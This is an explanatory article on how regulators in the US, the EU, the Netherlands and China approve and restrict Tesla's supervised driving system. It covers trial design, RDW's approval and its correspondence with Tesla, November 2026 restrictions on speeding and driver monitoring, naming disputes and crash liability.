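Even a detailed adjustment can't account for factors that nobody recorded, such as a driver switching FSD off because a junction looked awkward. A randomised trial could avoid this problem. Tesla would recruit owners who don't have FSD, give a randomly chosen half of them a free year of it, and count every major collision in both groups, whether or not the system was on. The comparison wouldn't depend on which miles drivers chose to drive with FSD or who was in control five seconds before impact.

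If owners given free FSD used it for a third of their miles, where a quarter of their collisions would normally occur, and it halved those collisions, their total would fall by 12.5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, Tesla would need about 880 major collisions in each group. At one major collision per 2.03 million miles and 12,000 miles per car a year, that means roughly 150,000 cars per group for a year. Few manufacturers could run such an experiment, but Tesla has the cars and already gives free trials of FSD. Measuring deaths would take far longer, and researchers would need police records to count pedestrians hit in collisions that didn't deploy an airbag.

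A trial would still measure the driver and the system together, as every figure in Tesla's report does. Researchers objected in comments to Reuters that Tesla compares the average human driver with another human driver who is using FSD. Tesla told European regulators that its low collision rates were partly due to driver monitoring and to drivers taking over when necessary. If those drivers prevented 99 of every 100 major collisions, the same cars without them would have a major collision about every 60,000 miles, 11 times as often as the average American vehicle does by Tesla's figures.

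## Approving and restricting supervised systems

Regulators have no randomised trial measuring how supervised systems affect crashes when they decide whether to allow them. In the United States, the manufacturer decides whether to sell a system, and NHTSA can object afterwards. In Europe, an authority has to approve the system before the first sale. Evidence about rare crashes is scarce, so whether a system is allowed can depend on who has to produce that evidence.

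### Self-certification and recall in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the government does not test the cars before sale. Manufacturers have nothing to certify for a feature that no standard covers. When the NTSB reported on the two Ford crashes in 2026, no federal standard set how well a Level 2 system must drive or how it must monitor its driver, so the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require driver monitoring. To turn that recommendation into a rule, NHTSA would have to publish a proposal, consider comments, issue a final text and give manufacturers time to comply. Manufacturers have until September 2029, for example, to meet the emergency-braking rule that NHTSA issued in 2024.

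A company can add a manoeuvre or loosen its driver monitoring overnight with a wireless update. NHTSA's main power is to investigate, in stages, whether the change creates a safety defect.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA collects complaints and crash reports and asks the manufacturer for data | Traffic violations by FSD (PE25012), opened in October 2025 |
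| Engineering analysis | NHTSA tests cars and examines the suspected defect in depth | FSD in poor visibility (EA26002), 17 months after the case began |
| Recall | The manufacturer tells owners about the defect and repairs it free of charge | Autopilot, December 2023, more than two years after the case began |
| Review of the remedy | NHTSA checks whether the repair worked | Autopilot, from April 2024 |

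If a manufacturer refuses to recall its cars, NHTSA can order a recall after a public meeting, and the manufacturer can fight the order in court. Few cases get that far. Tesla, for example, recalled Autopilot while disputing the agency's analysis.

This procedure gets new features to drivers quickly and gives the regulator evidence from real roads. But NHTSA has to show that a defect exists, often from reports that omit mileage and drivers' corrections. A manufacturer can also replace the software several times in 17 months, so few cars may still run the version the agency analysed by the time it finishes.

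### Approval before sale in Europe

In the European Union, a car needs advance type approval from a national authority, as RDW explains. The manufacturer applies to one authority, which checks the design against the rules, and the approval normally holds in every member state. The main rules for Level 2 systems are in UN Regulation 171. According to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*, an authority also tests every update before release and can refuse it.

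Rules written in advance can't anticipate every invention. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation therefore provides an exemption for new technology, in five steps:

1. The manufacturer shows a national authority that the technology is at least as safe as the rules it departs from.
2. The authority issues a provisional approval, valid only in its own country.
3. Other member states may recognise that approval on their own roads.
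4. The European Commission puts the request to a committee of national experts, who vote.
5. If they approve it, the technology becomes legal throughout the EU.

Tesla was not the first to use this route. RDW notes that Ford obtained an Article 39 approval for hands-free motorway driving with BlueCruise. BMW also has an approval for hands-off motorway driving with automated lane changes.

In Europe, a manufacturer has to prove that its system is safe, whereas in the United States, NHTSA has to prove that a system is defective. A system with too little evidence to prove either would, at least in principle, be allowed on the road in the United States but not in Europe. How strict the European requirement is depends on what the approval authority accepts as proof.

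### What the Dutch authority approved

RDW approved FSD (Supervised) for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that the system was approved under UN Regulation 171 and that the approval involved more than 400 requirements, while heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* reports that RDW cited Article 39. Both are probably right, because UN Regulation 171 covers much of what the system does and Tesla needed the Article 39 exemption for the rest, mainly hands-free driving away from highways.

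RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by the agency and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. The agency also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe. Its experts checked whether Tesla's data were complete and accurate, and reviewed the company's statistical analysis.

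RDW seriously examined how the car drives. If it averaged 30 miles per hour for all 3,000 hours, it covered 90,000 miles. At the Tesla volunteers' rate for version 14, it would have seen about 46 critical interventions, enough to estimate the system's failure rate to within roughly 30 percent. RDW has not published a failure rate, and the European software's rate may differ from the volunteers'.

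The evidence on supervision looks weaker. RDW compared data from European test cars that had the system with data from recent Teslas that didn't. According to Tesla's evidence dashboard, professional testers drove its test cars, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of better supervisors. RDW's public statements don't mention a trial in which ordinary owners faced a silent failure.

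RDW has also softened its conclusion. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver strictly. In June it called the system "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems". The June claim is close to the legal test in Article 39, but it doesn't establish that driving with the system is safer than driving without it.

RDW stresses that the American and European versions have different software and functions and are not directly comparable. This weakens some criticism of the Dutch approval based on American crashes, but it also makes Tesla's American crash rates weak evidence about the European product. Tesla nevertheless used those rates in a letter to RDW in November 2024, linking to its safety report and claiming that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving'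 safety data to European regulators* (2026). RDW says it did not rely on those statistics, and NL Times reports that Infrastructure Minister Vincent Karremans also rejected the accusation that Tesla had misled the agency.

After the approval, RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. This is sensible because owners' driving can supply evidence that the professional testers could not. The reports' value to everyone else depends on whether RDW publishes what it learns.

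### Tesla's correspondence with RDW

Reuters obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators. According to UA.News' *Tesla sought to reduce scope of FSD review in the Netherlands*, Tesla told RDW in November 2024 that starting vehicle tests by the end of the month was critically important to its management. In April 2025, Tesla disputed a €365,000 bill for five months' work and said it would not pay until it received an hourly account for every RDW employee on the project. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the agency could adjust or reduce its work.

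Tesla also wanted to submit its own test reports instead of having an inspector present, and RDW proposed watching some of the tests remotely. When Tesla objected to a meeting about wireless updates, an RDW representative replied that the agency did not want to go too deeply into technical details. RDW agreed to give Tesla advance notice of specific tests and the names of its safety drivers. According to MotorBox's *Tesla FSD in Europa*, RDW wrote in another email of "shared objectives" with Tesla.

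RDW replies that it assesses every manufacturer's system objectively and independently, and that talking to manufacturers during an assessment is normal. Much of this is fair, since an authority can't test a complicated car without the manufacturer's help, and companies dispute invoices. Neither UA.News nor MotorBox identifies a safety test that RDW dropped under pressure. But a company that pays for its own assessment, and could have applied to another country's authority, has some leverage over how thorough the assessment is, and the emails suggest that Tesla used it.

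RDW could answer the suspicion by publishing its results. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that RDW declined to say how it had evaluated the tests, citing its duty to protect manufacturers' information. In April 2025, Tesla had asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release one document. RDW told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and has not withheld information at Tesla's request.

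Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped to draft European rules on automated driving, saw no reason why RDW couldn't publish details of its tests and Tesla's performance. Camera software and network designs may well be trade secrets, but it is much harder to argue that the number of times a tester had to brake for a red light is one. Other road users would learn more from that number than from the statement that the car passed.

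### The restrictions of November 2026

Other governments objected mainly to speeding and weak driver monitoring. Drivers could set a *speed margin*, the percentage by which the car could exceed the limit. Sweden's transport administration wanted the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to speed, according to TechCentral.ie. France said in July that it would not approve the system in its current form because it allowed speeding and did too little to ensure that drivers paid attention. Germany negotiated, and on 6 October its transport minister announced that Tesla would limit the margin to 10 percent and promised to support a quick European approval.

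RDW approved that change on 3 November. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that the maximum margin above the speed limit fell from 50 percent to 10 percent and returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. On a street with a 50-kilometre-per-hour limit, the old setting allowed 75 and the new one allows 55. Hard braking takes about 31 metres from 75 and 17 from 55, so the change can matter a great deal when the driver notices an error late. The new setting still lets the car break the speed limit, so it falls short of what Sweden asked for.

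The same approval put the name Tesla Assisted Driving on the car's screen and in its manual. Tesla had been using that name on its European websites since 8 October. Germany's transport ministry had called "Full Self-Driving" somewhat misleading.

A second approval followed on 16 November, according to Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa*. It concerned driver monitoring as well as speed:

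- The car warns an inattentive driver sooner.
- If the driver looks away while the system is carrying out a manoeuvre, the car records a full *strike*, a violation that counts towards a lockout.
- The driver must hold the wheel above 130 kilometres per hour.
- To raise the maximum speed above the one the system has chosen, the driver must confirm the change with the scroll wheel.
- If the car then exceeds the speed limit, the limit sign on the screen flashes red.

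IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制* reports that Tesla would add more safeguards against misuse and improve the underlying driving model. RDW tested the changes on a track and on public roads and found no adverse effects. It has not disclosed how much sooner the warnings come or what the new safeguards are, so outsiders can't compare them with the limits in UN Regulation 171.

The strike during manoeuvres seems the most useful change. Drivers have less time to correct an error when the car is turning or changing lanes, so looking away is more dangerous than on a straight road. The rule for hands above 130 km/h will affect few journeys, since most European motorways have limits at or below that speed. It would matter more on German motorways without a limit if Germany admits the system.

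All of these changes apply to cars with Hardware 4 or newer.

### Looser prompts in the United States

UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* contrasts the European restrictions with Tesla's recent relaxation of its American reminders.

| | Europe, after the November approvals | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Tesla Assisted Driving | FSD (Supervised) |
| Hands off the wheel | Up to 130 km/h | At any speed |
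| Recent change to reminders | Earlier, with a full strike during manoeuvres | Fewer prompts |
| Who decides on an update | Tesla and RDW | Tesla |

In November 2025 Musk told shareholders that Tesla would in effect allow texting while driving with FSD within a month or two. A month later an owner asked whether version 14.2.1 allowed it, and Musk replied that it depended on the traffic situation. Texting while driving is illegal in 49 US states, and Tesla's terms make the driver responsible. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain his post as part of its investigation into crashes in poor visibility.

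If the camera has become better at recognising an attentive driver, Tesla can remove reminders that were false alarms without missing dangerous lapses more often. Letting drivers text is much harder to defend, because the car can't reliably identify safe moments for texting unless it can predict its own silent failures.

### The European vote

By mid-November ten countries had recognised the Dutch approval: Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Fakti.bg's *EU postpones discussion on Tesla’s Autopilot* also lists Italy among the countries that have begun to introduce the system. Countries that recognise the approval may still examine the system themselves. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), spent part of the year assessing it for Finnish conditions. Traficom told Reuters that the system often makes safer decisions than a human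 driver, but it worried about steep, winding roads and about whether drivers could safely take over after a sudden mistake.

The committee next meets on 15 December 2026. According to TechCentral.ie, the draft agenda lists the Dutch request "with possible vote", after meetings in June and October ended without one. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

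The population rule will be the harder one to meet. The Netherlands and the ten countries that recognised its approval have roughly 16 percent of the EU's population. Germany and Italy, which have both called for quick approval, would bring the total to 13 countries and about 47 percent. If all 13 voted in favour, Tesla would still need at least two more countries and another 18 percent of the population. Spain and Poland together would be just about enough. France cannot block the request alone, but with 15 percent of the population it could make up much of a blocking group. It has been testing two cars since September and plans to have the results before the vote.

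Sources disagree about what a rejection would mean. Teslarati's *Dutch regulator RDW confirms Tesla FSD February 2026 target*, which predates the approval, says that if the vote failed, the exemption would remain valid in the Netherlands and other countries could decide for themselves. According to TechCentral.ie, the Danish road authority says that the Dutch approval and every national approval based on it would lapse after six months. The Danish account is probably more reliable because it is later and covers what would happen to Denmark's own recognition. A postponement would leave the existing approvals in place.

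### Hands-free driving in towns

The vote overlaps with the dispute over extending UN Regulation 171. The 02 series of amendments allows a car to start manoeuvres by itself away from highways, but drivers must keep their hands on the wheel there. Tesla's exemption allows hands-free driving on city streets. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) objects that the system appears to go beyond the 02 series, which the campaign group already considered too permissive. An EU approval would therefore let one manufacturer offer hands-free city driving while the new international rules still forbid it.

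Manufacturers have a reasonable case for extending the rules. A good camera may supervise drivers better than a wheel sensor, both in towns and on highways. If drivers must approve every lane change, they have to respond to prompts while watching traffic, and may start approving them by habit. Updated rules would also subject new functions to common tests, instead of leaving each company to seek its own exemption. RDW relies on part of this argument when it says Tesla's continuous monitoring makes the system at least as safe as others.

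Norway objected that the 02 series might bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. The objection has some force here, because a driver who neither steers nor decides when to turn has little to do except wait for a mistake. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) also objects to the procedure, warning that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on one national approval.

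The two sides disagree partly about what a hands-free car with a camera should be compared with. Regulators could require both a camera and hands on the wheel in towns, as the 02 series does, so a car that monitors only the wheel isn't the only possible baseline. Supporters of hands-free driving in towns need to show that it does at least as well as that combination, and the comparisons RDW has described don't test this.

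RDW's claim that the system improves safety when people use it correctly also has a weakness, since any supervised system looks good if one assumes the driver corrects every error.

### China's mandatory standard

China also requires official approval before sale, and its mandatory standard for Level 2 systems takes effect in January 2027. The industry ministry's September 2025 draft covered everything from basic lane-keeping to systems that follow a route through a city. It required the car to detect both hands off the wheel and eyes off the road, to strengthen its warnings if the driver didn't respond, and to bar drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention from using the system. The draft resembles the UN rules much more than the American approach.

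The ministry had already restricted marketing in April 2025, weeks after three people died in a crash involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance. It told manufacturers not to exaggerate what their systems could do and to avoid terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertising. It also tightened control over wireless updates. Most new passenger cars in China already offer Level 2, so a modest improvement in monitoring could affect far more drivers than Europe's decision about Tesla. The effect will depend partly on how strictly officials enforce the rules in cars that people already own.

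### Names and supervision

A product's name is often the first thing a driver learns about how much supervision it needs. In 2019 IIHS asked about 2,000 people about five systems, giving them only the names. Nearly half (48 percent) thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for each of the other names. The survey measured first impressions, not driving behavior, and owners also learn from the car itself. But an owner who infers from the name that the car drives itself may take every uneventful trip as confirmation.

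California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla over its use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was misleading, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state unless the company corrected its marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which newmobility.news' *Tesla’s FSD lands in Europe via the Netherlands* (2026) describes as a legal obligation. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and dropped the threatened suspension. Tesla sued that month to have the finding overturned.

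The case led to new wording but no changes to the cars. A clearer name should help new buyers most, since they have little other information about the system. It will help less with an owner whose car has stopped correctly at 1,000 red lights, and a chief executive can easily undo its effect by saying that drivers may text.

### Who pays when supervision fails

Liability affects supervision because it gives drivers and manufacturers reasons to prevent crashes. A manufacturer gains little from better monitoring if the driver always bears the whole cost of a crash. Drivers still have their own safety to think of when the manufacturer always bears that cost, but they have less reason to watch the road.

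In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla and a driver each partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver's Tesla, on Autopilot, went through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

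The jury assigned 67 percent of the blame to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal.

The verdict matters because the driver's obvious negligence did not clear the manufacturer. If higher courts uphold it, manufacturers will have a financial reason to enforce their systems' limits even where no regulation requires them to. The verdict does not show that Autopilot was more dangerous than manual driving, and it concerns older technology than FSD.

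European drivers also remain responsible while Tesla's system is on, as RDW points out. The manufacturer can still face claims over a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. An injured person may therefore have a claim over faulty driving software even if the driver should have corrected its mistake. Courts will still have to decide when a missed stop sign is a defect and when it is a mistake that the manufacturer sold the car expecting the driver to catch.
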